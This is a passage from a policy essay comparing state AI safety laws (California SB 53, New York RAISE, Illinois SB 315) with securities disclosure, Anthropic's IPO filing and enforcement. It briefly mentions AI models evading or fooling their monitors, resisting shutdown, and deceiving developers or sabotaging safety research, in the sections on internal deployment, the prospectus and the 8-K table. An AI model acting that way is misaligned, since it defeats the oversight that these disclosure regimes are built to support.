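The table compares SB 53 with the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework from 1 January 2028 |
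| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | More than 10^26 operations |
| Large frontier developer | Also more than $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | As in California |
| Transparency report | Before or at release | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
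| Summary of internal deployment risk | Every three months, or on another schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on another schedule the state agrees to |
| Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours from having reason to believe that one occurred |
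| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency, and the attorney general for incidents |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, with a share of the running costs | Every year, with a share of the running costs |
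| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |

In each state only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York and Illinois can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration.

As with a licence, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current registration statement on file. The statement covers names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but the laws give officials no power to withhold registration because a model is dangerous.

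The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. In the other two states, the 72 hours can begin once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief, so a company can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion.

In Illinois, a large developer's transparency reports during 2027 must summarise assessments made under its safety framework, even though the state will not require a framework until 2028. This probably matters little in practice, because California already requires one.

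New York's office can write rules to implement the Act and can consider requiring more information, including accounts of what happened after an incident. California's emergency office can make rules only to accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's own. New York could be the first of the three states to specify in detail what a risk report must contain, because it could do so without a new statute.

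### The company's own standards

None of the three laws sets a level of acceptable risk. A large developer must define the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, but it chooses where to put them and may release a model that crosses one if its framework allows this. The laws do require the developer to follow its framework, and breaking it carries the same maximum penalty as lying about it.

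A reasonable argument for this design is that it makes developers' existing promises binding without requiring legislators to agree on how much risk is too much. California's legislature found that the major developers already wrote such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough for the public to rely on their reports. Companies can also revise their methods as testing improves, without waiting for the law to be amended.

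A weakness of the law is that it enforces precise promises much more effectively than vague ones. Suppose two large developers, Alder and Birch, both worry about attacks on industrial control software. Alder's framework commits it to testing every new model for at least 30 days, having an outside group repeat the tests, and withholding any model that succeeds in more than 10 percent of attempted attacks. Birch's framework commits it to assessing cyber risk by methods appropriate to the model and applying proportionate safeguards.

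Both companies then fall behind schedule. Each tests its new model for 12 days with no outsiders involved, finds that it succeeds in 14 percent of attempts, and releases it.

| Question | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Was 12 days long enough? | No, its framework requires 30 | Unclear, its framework gives no number |
| Did it need outside testers? | Yes | Unclear |
| Could it release at 14 percent? | No, its limit is 10 | Yes, if its safeguards were proportionate |
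| What must the attorney general prove? | Dates, names and one percentage | That Birch's methods or safeguards were inadequate |

Alder has broken its framework in three ways, and a lawyer could show this with a calendar and the test logs. To show that Birch broke its own framework, the lawyer would have to prove that 12 days of testing was inappropriate or that the safeguards were disproportionate. That would require experts to argue about how to test AI models, which is the kind of judgement a disclosure law is supposed to spare the state. Yet the two companies behaved identically, and Alder had been more informative.

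Alder can avoid the problem next time by making its framework vaguer or by raising its limit to 15 percent before the release. If it changes the limit, it must publish a justification within 30 days, but SB 53 sets no standard for the justification and does not explicitly require Alder to publish it before the release.

Some parts of the laws limit vagueness. A framework that omits thresholds does not comply, because they are among the ten required topics. Birch must also summarise its assessment results, so readers may learn about the 14 percent even if its framework omits it, though a summary need not include every figure. From January 2027, New York's requirement to describe the topics "in detail" gives its officials grounds in the text to reject Birch's wording. The Act does not define how much detail is enough, so this will depend on the new office's rules or on a court.

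### What companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) is the most systematic measurement of what AI companies disclose. It predates SB 53's first day in force, so it is useful as a baseline but cannot show whether the law worked. The index scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, covering what goes into a model (such as training data and computing power), the model itself and its release, and its use and effects. This is the latest edition of the index that supplied the low 2024 figures in the California report.

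For *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Stanford CRFM asked 23 companies for a report on their main model. It scored 13 companies, seven of which wrote their own reports, including Google, OpenAI and Meta. CRFM compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, from public information. It used AI agents for some of the search and checked every item by hand. Companies could then respond to their scores.

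| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in a middle group that averaged 36. Among the companies in both of the last two editions, Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2.

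The fall of 17 points probably overstates the decline. The 2025 edition replaced many of the indicators and added companies new to the index, including xAI. The 2024 average had also risen partly because companies were writing reports for the index for the first time, which gave new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. But some companies did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

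For the risks that SB 53 covers, the detailed findings are more useful than the averages. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclosed some tests of capabilities and risks, but often revealed too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only some let outsiders test a model before release. None adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, which matters because a model can score well on questions it was trained on.

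SB 53 fills some of these gaps. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and Midjourney shared nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them. In California, a large frontier developer can no longer lawfully withhold all of this information when it releases a model, and it must also state how far outsiders took part in its assessments. But the Act doesn't require developers to describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat a test, or to report any figure on overlap. It also doesn't cover most of what the index measures, such as the sources of training data or the effects of models on the economy, so a company could comply fully and still score badly.

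Wan and colleagues doubt that market forces will improve disclosure on many of these subjects. They suggest that the biggest developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. This supports making some disclosure compulsory, though it also suggests that companies will publish the minimum where the law lets them decide how much to disclose.

California will not give its own account of the first year until January 2027, when its official overviews of incidents and employee reports begin. Those overviews will not show whether the published risk summaries were accurate or complete.

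### Models in use inside the company

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party for use. A company does not have to publish a report on a new model that only its own researchers use, however capable the model is. The public can still read the framework's section on internal use, and the state receives the quarterly summary.

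Charnock and colleagues note that SB 53 does not specify what companies should disclose about internal deployment. The law requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company that does few assessments has little to submit. Charnock and colleagues also cite a concern that a duty to publish unflattering findings could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely.

The proposal covers models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can also use those models. The same model may be fairly harmless when it answers a customer's questions but much more dangerous when it can edit the code that trains its successor. A report written for the public release may not cover the second use.

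They list questions about capabilities, use, safeguards and governance, and would start with the four that they think offer the most benefit for the least burden:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do its internal models differ in capability from the ones it sells?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

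The last question shows what the present laws lack. If a company tells the state each quarter that it has assessed the risk from internal deployment and considers it low, an official can do little with that. If the company instead had to report that human experts reviewed 90 percent of changes in March, 70 percent in June and 40 percent in September, the official could see, without understanding the code, that people were losing oversight of it. The longer list also covers how long models work without human direction, and whether anyone has tested their ability to fool the systems that monitor them.

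Companies have reasons to resist disclosure. Rivals could learn how a developer organises its research, and might speed up their own work if they saw it shifting computing power towards internal models. Details of the monitoring could help attackers, or a misaligned model, evade it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that companies publish only summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. Companies already publish some of this information. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and Anthropic has disclosed that it set aside 24 hours for safety tests before using Mythos widely within the company.

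The proposal would have companies report after every significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot easily check these reports. Customers and researchers can test a released model against its report, but nobody outside the company can test an internal one. Charnock and colleagues still think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because the reports leave a written record that regulators can use if a claim later proves false. That seems optimistic, since the record is confidential and the evidence against it would have to come from the company's own staff.

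Outside access has produced better evidence. A researcher from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Later in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, though SB 53 did not require it. METR used this access for the first assessment of internal deployment risk across several companies.

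## Which parts of securities disclosure carry over to AI

Securities disclosure depends on more than a duty to publish. Investors can act on what they read, company accounts share a common unit, a legal test separates important facts from trivial ones, auditors check the figures, and a false statement can cost a company billions. AI regulation can copy some of these features fairly easily, but it has no good substitute for investors.

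### A reader who can act

An investor who learns that the pump maker may lose its largest customer can offer $15 a share instead of $20, or decline to invest. She takes on the risk only if she chooses to, and the lower price compensates her for it. The company also raises less money, which gives its managers a reason to deal with the problem.

Someone who reads in a transparency report that a model could help make a biological weapon has no such choice. If she cancels her subscription, the company loses perhaps $20 a month, but she remains just as exposed to the risk, and nobody pays her for bearing it.

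Some readers of these disclosures have more influence. A bank that buys access for 50,000 employees can demand better safeguards, though it will mostly want to protect its own data and customers. An insurer can charge a careless developer more, but it will base the premium on its own exposure. If a policy pays out at most $1 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $1 billion or $1 trillion.

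In the stock market, many private buyers judge whether a company is worth its price, so no official has to. With catastrophic risk, the reader who can act for the public is usually an official, such as a legislator or an attorney general, so somebody in government eventually has to understand the reports. Publication makes this easier, because outside researchers can read the same reports and explain them. But the government's lack of expertise still matters, contrary to the simplest argument for disclosure.

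### Why shareholders can ignore most of a catastrophe

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the value of their shares but do not have to pay the company's debts. A risk can therefore be trivial to them and enormous for everyone else, even if shareholders know all the facts.

Suppose a company is worth $1.1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value at the $83 a share it charged when it went public in November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Suppose also that its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster in the coming year, and that the company would have to pay for all the damage until its money ran out.

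| Damage if it happens | Expected loss to the victims, before compensation | Shareholders' loss if it happens | Shareholders' expected loss | Per $83 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 billion | $100 million | Under 1 cent |
| $1.1 trillion | $1.1 billion | $1.1 trillion | $1.1 billion | 8 cents |
| $20 trillion | $20 billion | $1.1 trillion | $1.1 billion | 8 cents |
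| $100 trillion | $100 billion | $1.1 trillion | $1.1 billion | 8 cents |

Once the damage passes $1.1 trillion, shareholders' expected loss stays at 0.1 percent of the company's value, even if the disaster becomes 90 times worse. A court might still find the risk material, since some investors would want to know about a small chance of losing everything, but the risk would hardly move the share price.

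Now suppose that a $5 billion safeguard would remove the risk of the $20 trillion disaster. Society would gain from it, because it prevents an expected loss of $20 billion, but it would save shareholders only $1.1 billion, so even an investor who had read every test log would want the company to skip it.

The example probably makes the company's incentives look better than they are. Victims would have to prove that the model caused their losses, and they could collect only what the company owned. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, which is less than 1 percent of $20 trillion. Much of the rest of its market value reflects hoped-for profits, which might disappear after a disaster.

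Some shareholders do have a reason to care about the rest of the damage. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would lose money on nearly all of them in a $20 trillion disaster, so it might want Anthropic to buy the safeguard. But the fund could not insist on this, because Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes. Extinction is an even harder case. The commentator Zvi observes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's stock and bonds would "perform identically". Nobody could profit from having predicted extinction, so market prices cannot contain a useful warning of it.

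### Units, materiality, auditors and penalties

Company accounts are in dollars and follow shared rules, so an investor can compare the pump maker's profit with a competitor's. Safety tests have no such shared standard. Suppose Alder reports that its model succeeded in 14 percent of attacks on industrial control software, and Birch reports 9 percent. This doesn't show that Birch's model is safer, because Birch may have given it ten minutes for each attempt while Alder allowed a whole day. Even the amount of computation used in training depends on how one counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) whether the total should include the computation that produced artificial training data, or the work repeated when a training run fails.

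Other facts can be reported in ordinary units, such as days of testing, numbers of incidents, or the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviewed. A law could require these figures now, but they measure how careful the company was, and an official would still not know how dangerous the model is.

A materiality test carries over if the law changes whose losses count. California's SB 53 does this by defining catastrophic risk in terms of deaths and property damage. It sets a numerical threshold for the size of the harm, but for probability it requires only that the risk be "material". The pump maker's managers can check how often customers who sought other bids left, but AI developers have no record of past catastrophes, so two honest companies could reach very different conclusions about the same model.

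AI safety disclosure mostly lacks an equivalent to financial auditors. An accounting firm audits the financial statements of a listed AI company, but its opinion does not cover the company's safety tests. Groups such as METR examine models and safeguards, but they have no agreed standards comparable to accounting rules, and no official body licenses them.

Penalties would be the easiest part to copy, but those in state AI laws are so far much smaller. Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold about 980 million shares in the offering. If the registration statement contained an important falsehood, and the truth pushed the shares $10 below the offering price, buyers could claim up to $9.8 billion. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. However, the securities claim would compensate people who overpaid for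 shares, not people injured by the model.

### What Anthropic's prospectus reveals

Anthropic and OpenAI had both confidentially filed draft IPO papers with the SEC by early June 2026 (Dina, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*, 2026). Anthropic published its filing on 26 October, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Its IPO raised $81.3 billion, the most on record. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, had listed in June. OpenAI postponed its plans to list and is still private. Its president, Greg Brockman, has said he thinks it will be ready in 2027, according to a Reuters report relayed in Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*.

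The risk section of Anthropic's filing is unusually frank. It takes up 93 of 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In it, Anthropic warns that models could resist shutdown, that a flawed model could pass its flaws to successors in ways that are hard to detect, and that new models might arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them properly. Anthropic also concedes that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

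An investor can learn from these warnings that the company considers such events possible, but not how likely they are or how often a particular model misbehaved in a particular test. The SEC's forms do not require the company to disclose those likelihoods or any test results. Broad warnings also protect the company, because an investor who sues after a disaster will have to explain why she bought the shares after reading them.

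Readers disagree about how frank the filing is. Zvi thinks it plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He also reads it as putting recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, at the core of the business plan. In his account, Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

The prospectus is more informative about the company's incentives than about its models. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion of it due within a year. Much of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed. Readers can therefore see that a six-month delay for safety work would be very expensive, which helps them judge a promise to delay. A system card would not normally include this financial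 information.

The filing also shows who could order such a delay. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors. Ordinary shareholders can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the co-founders' company or the trust.

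The warnings seem to have deterred few buyers. The shares opened at $111.50, 34 percent above the offering price. Investors may have believed the warnings and still bought because they expected a large profit if no catastrophe occurred, which is a reasonable calculation for someone who can lose only what they paid for the shares.

On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe." Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes the full statement. Amodei has now made this promise to public investors, who can sue over false statements. But it contains no date, test or threshold, so it would be about as hard to enforce as Birch's vague framework. An investor would have a better case if Amodei had claimed that a model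 passed a test it had failed.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. In principle this lets them buy the $5 billion safeguard, but the duty is weak in practice because Delaware law, which governs the company, lets only shareholders sue to enforce it.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposes that Anthropic use its public benefit status as the basis for a second document, a "Public Risk Statement" about the risks to people other than investors. It would explain, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. He notes that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. He would look for such omissions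 using a register of AI harms that he runs, so he has some stake in the proposal. The statement would better inform the public without giving it any new power to refuse the risks.

### Adding AI incidents to SEC filings

The most developed plan for using the SEC's existing tools comes from Strauss and colleagues, who lead the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, a research nonprofit. They want the SEC to publish guidance on which AI risks are material, and to add a section to the annual 10-K on who oversees AI, how the company tests and monitors it, and which outside suppliers it depends on. They also want a dedicated item for AI incidents on Form 8-K, the SEC's form for urgent news. Their plan includes prosecutions for false claims about AI.

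Strauss and colleagues base the plan on the SEC's 2023 rule for cyberattacks. Under that rule, a company must report an attack within four business days of deciding it is material, and must describe its defences and oversight every year. The SEC had issued guidance on the subject in 2011, so companies had twelve years to prepare. They judge that the rule, along with strong enforcement, has produced quicker and more comparable reports.

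To show that AI needs something similar, they collected 7,856 Form 8-K filings about AI, which 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. Most concerned business deals or financial results. A language model classified two-thirds of the filings with enough text to classify as positive news, and safety rarely came up. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data cannot show whether companies hid AI incidents or had none to report. Their evidence on annual reports is more direct. By one count, 56 percent of the 500 largest American companies named AI as a risk in their 2024 reports, but a separate study found that companies such as Netflix and Salesforce did so in generic language.

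The cyber rule is a good precedent where an incident hurts the company as well as other people. If thieves steal a customer database, the company soon faces lawsuits and lost sales, so investors want to know. The proposed AI item has the same kind of trigger, a meaningful effect on the company's operations, customers, compliance or financial results. It would therefore cover quite different events from SB 53.

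| Event | Proposed AI item on Form 8-K | SB 53 incident report |
|---|---|---|
| An outage stops customers' products for 12 hours | Yes, if costly enough | No |
| A bank's AI misprices thousands of loans | Yes, if costly enough (the bank reports) | No |
| Thieves copy a model's weights but have not used them | Probably, unless the company reports it as a cyberattack | No |
| During ordinary work inside the company, a model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, and no customer notices | Probably not | Yes, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
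| A model carries out an unsupervised cyberattack that kills 60 people | Almost certainly | Yes |

The securities approach works well for the stolen weights. They are among a developer's most valuable assets, so investors would want to know about the theft at once, while California's law requires a report only once somebody is hurt. The approach works worst for the deceptive model, which might be the most important event in the table but has no effect on revenue.

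Strauss and colleagues would include "impactful changes to safety guardrails" among the incidents their guidance defines, so their plan covers some safety matters, but it deliberately leaves out the largest risks. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) argue in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* that the idea of a runaway superintelligence has no place in corporate filings, which should cover the commercial risks of AI. A year later, Anthropic's prospectus nevertheless mentioned models that resist shutdown, evidently because the company's lawyers thought a reasonable investor might care about them.

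### Private companies and the size of the developer

SEC reports come mainly from public companies, and in 2025 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was one. The JOBS Act of 2012 made it easier for companies to stay private. Before then, a company with more than $10 million in assets generally had to start reporting once it had 500 shareholders. The act raised the limit to 2,000, or 500 who do not qualify as wealthy or sophisticated investors, and mostly stopped counting employees. An investment fund that pools money from hundreds of people can count as a single shareholder.

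Strauss and colleagues would count the people behind such funds, and would also make a company report once it had raised, for example, $1 billion through the main exemption for private fundraising. In *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, Moini suggests triggers such as valuation or revenue instead. A company that met one would file the usual annual and quarterly reports without having to list its shares. Moini writes that this would need no new statute, which seems doubtful because Congress wrote the shareholder test into the 1934 Act and changed it by statute in 2012.

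Anthropic's listing has made this less urgent, but OpenAI still publishes no such reports, and a future developer could stay private for years. A size trigger would be worth having for the financial information alone, since a developer running out of money may be tempted to cut its testing short. Moini says the trigger would not be a safety regime and calls securities law the wrong tool for regulating safety.

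Ball and Ramakrishnan take a different lesson from financial regulation. They argue that safety law should apply to large developers as companies, whatever models they train. For example, it could cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They leave open what duties these companies would have, which could range from light disclosure to something stricter.

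They argue in part that a model's properties are a poor guide to its danger. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, improved by "thinking" for longer when it answered a question, and the much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding. A threshold based on training computation would almost certainly have missed o1-mini. If a law instead covered models found to have dangerous capabilities, a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for them.

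Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks don't belong to any one model. A developer may fail to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its security systems. It may also combine models that are harmless separately. They imagine one model that is highly capable but knows nothing special about biological weapons, and a weaker one that has the knowledge. A report on either model alone would not reveal the danger of combining them. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a medicine doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

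Securities law fits AI best where it places continuing duties on a company and makes executives certify the company's controls as well as its figures. For AI, such duties could apply to developers whose spending passes a threshold. Spending is easier to check than danger, and a listed company's accounts provide a starting point. However, a spending threshold could miss a developer that spent $200 million and copied its competitors' methods well. SB 53 is a compromise that combines a computation threshold with a revenue test and covers risk management across the company.

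### Trade secrets, attackers and free speech

Companies have three main objections to publishing what they know, and xAI has raised two of them in a lawsuit challenging AB 2013. This separate California law has required developers since January 2026 to publish a summary of the data used to train their generative AI systems. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the data, whether the developer bought it, and whether it includes personal information.

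xAI argues that its datasets are trade secrets, and that forcing it to reveal them would take its property without compensation. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that training data could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had described the industry in general terms without showing what was special about its own data. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries. That weakens xAI's claim, though a competitor could have less to hide. The property argument may be stronger for systems that xAI released before the law existed, because it could not have known that it would have to describe their data.

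xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. American courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make a business state plain facts about its products, but they are stricter when a law reaches beyond commerce. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the judge's reasoning. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help customers choose between models. He then applied a middle level of scrutiny, under which the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary.

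The judge thought it "strains credulity" that no customer could use the information. But he also saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because evidence might show that such general summaries do little to help customers. The federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November, and its judges seemed sceptical of xAI, as Atkins reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026). The judges cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

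The reasoning in this case would protect some safety disclosures better than others. "The model succeeded in three attempts out of ten" is a fact about a product that customers can buy, while a statement about whether the remaining risk to humanity is acceptable is closer to an opinion on a public controversy. If a company uses a model only internally, there are no customers to inform, so a state would need a different justification for requiring the company to publish a report on it. SB 53 leaves most of these judgements to the company, which may help the law survive a challenge.

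The same problem has arisen in securities law. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down part of an SEC rule that made companies state whether their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", meaning free of minerals that financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The rule had a humanitarian purpose, and the court refused to review it as leniently as courts review advertising rules. A public safety duty could therefore still be challenged if it were moved into SEC filings.

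The remaining objection, that a report can help attackers, applies much more to methods than to results. A developer can publish that its safeguards failed in 3 percent of attempts without printing the prompts that defeated them. Similarly, the SEC's cyber rule lets companies leave out technical details that would hamper their response to an attack, and the US attorney general can delay a report that would endanger national security or public safety. But even a bare result can be risky. If a developer reports that its model is good at finding flaws in one widely used type of industrial controller, criminals learn that those controllers are worth searching for flaws.

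### Filing in confidence

A developer can avoid most of these problems by giving the details only to the government. Competitors and attackers do not see them, and the free-speech objection is weaker because the company is not making a public statement. The government can also ask for much more, including test logs, the prompts that defeated the safeguards, and the design of the monitoring system. SB 53 already takes this approach to internal deployment and incidents.

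Securities law uses confidentiality more sparingly than SB 53 does. SEC staff reviewed Anthropic's draft in private, but the company had to publish the filing before it could sell any shares, so investors received the information before they had to decide whether to buy. Under SB 53, the public never receives the individual reports.

When companies file disclosures in confidence, officials are the only outside readers, and they may not read them well. The short seller James Chanos became suspicious of Enron from its public reports at a time when SEC staff had stopped reviewing them. If Enron had filed those reports in confidence, investors would have had only the SEC to protect them.

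Secrecy also makes lies harder for insiders to catch. In the water utility example, the engineer could expose the false figure because the company had published it. If the company had sent the figure only to a state office, she might never have seen it.

It would be better to split the report. The company would publish the result, the number of attempts, the days of testing and the names of any outside testers, and file the prompts and logs with the state. Competitors would learn little from the public part, and the engineer could still recognise a false number. The split would fail where the result itself is dangerous to publish, as with the industrial controllers. The company could then show the figure to its own testing staff, who would have a legal right to report errors to the state. That way, someone who knows the true result would at least have seen the company's claim.

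## How false or missing safety statements are caught and punished

An engineer who recognises a false number in a safety report can only alert others. Someone with legal authority then has to prove that the statement was false and punishable by law. In the United States, that could be a state attorney general, using SB 53 or a consumer-protection law, or the SEC, using securities law. These laws require quite different proof.

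### What the enforcer must prove

Under SB 53's false-statement rule, California's attorney general must show that a developer made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not misstate whether it follows its own safety framework. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the rule exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so managers who sincerely believed a test result but never looked at the logs could still be liable.

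The Act doesn't specify which side has to prove good faith. Courts usually put that burden on whoever claims an exception, which would help the state, because the company holds the emails and logs.

California's Unfair Competition Law is much broader. It bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Courts read "fraudulent" loosely, so the state has to show that a statement was likely to deceive members of the public, but not that the company meant to deceive them or that anybody lost money. Other states have similar laws, and Florida's attorney general used one in June 2026 to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over alleged harm to ChatGPT users. The attorney general is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

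Securities fraud is harder to prove because Rule 10b-5 requires intent or recklessness, though negligence is enough under some other provisions, including one that covers raising money with a false statement. Rule 10b-5 also applies when private companies sell shares, so the SEC could sue a private developer that misled investors about its safety record during a funding round.

### AI washing

The SEC's first cases about false AI claims concerned "AI washing", which means exaggerating how much AI a company uses or how well that AI works. None of them involved catastrophic risk.

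In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had advertised that its AI used clients' data to choose investments, but the SEC found that its AI could not do this. Delphia admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 but kept making similar claims. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser, a claim it could not back up. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

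In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for staff to take orders, but most orders needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine. Three months later, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $42 million on the claim that AI completed customers' purchases. They allege that workers abroad completed the purchases by hand.

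In each of these cases, the SEC had to find out whether the AI system existed and who did the work, which it could do with interviews and company records. It did not have to judge whether the system was any good. Some safety claims are just as simple to check. If a developer states that an outside group tested its model for a month, an investigator can call the group. But interviews and company records cannot settle a claim about how dangerous the model is.

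### Facts, promises, opinions and silence

The kind of statement also affects what an enforcer has to prove. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer with the precise safety framework, tests a new model for 12 days. The table shows what Alder might publish and what would make it liable.

| What Alder publishes | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false fact: "We tested this model for 30 days." | The error is material, and Alder lacked good faith or a reasonable basis | The claim was likely to deceive the public | The error matters to investors, and Alder knew of it or was reckless |
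| A promise: "We will test every model for 30 days." | Alder broke it, if it is in the safety framework | The promise was likely to mislead people about Alder's practices | Alder did not mean to keep it when it made it |
| An opinion: "We believe the remaining risk is low." | Alder did not believe this, or had no reasonable basis | The opinion implied facts that were untrue | Alder did not believe this, or knowingly left out facts that undercut it |
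| A half-truth: "The model passed our biological tests" (it failed the cyber tests) | The omission made the report materially misleading | The omission was likely to deceive the public | The omission misled investors, and Alder knew of it or was reckless |

SB 53 is unusually strict about promises. A large developer breaks the law whenever it fails to follow its framework, even if it made the promise sincerely and tried to keep it. The good-faith exception covers only false statements, so it doesn't excuse a broken promise or a required item missing from a transparency report. The attorney general can treat such a report as incomplete without showing that the omission misled anyone.

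Opinions are the hardest statements to challenge under all three laws, which gives companies a reason to write opinions instead of facts. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discussed whether the penalty for false statements would make companies say less about catastrophic risk. One thought the penalty does more good than harm as long as the law also forces companies to give details. That seems right, and it makes SB 53's lack of detailed reporting forms a bigger weakness than it first appears.

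### Comparing one document with another

The easiest way to find a violation is to compare what a company promised with what it later published. Anyone can do this without a subpoena. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 based on such comparisons.

The first accusation came in February 2026, days after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the model was the first OpenAI had rated "high" for cyber risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, calls for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

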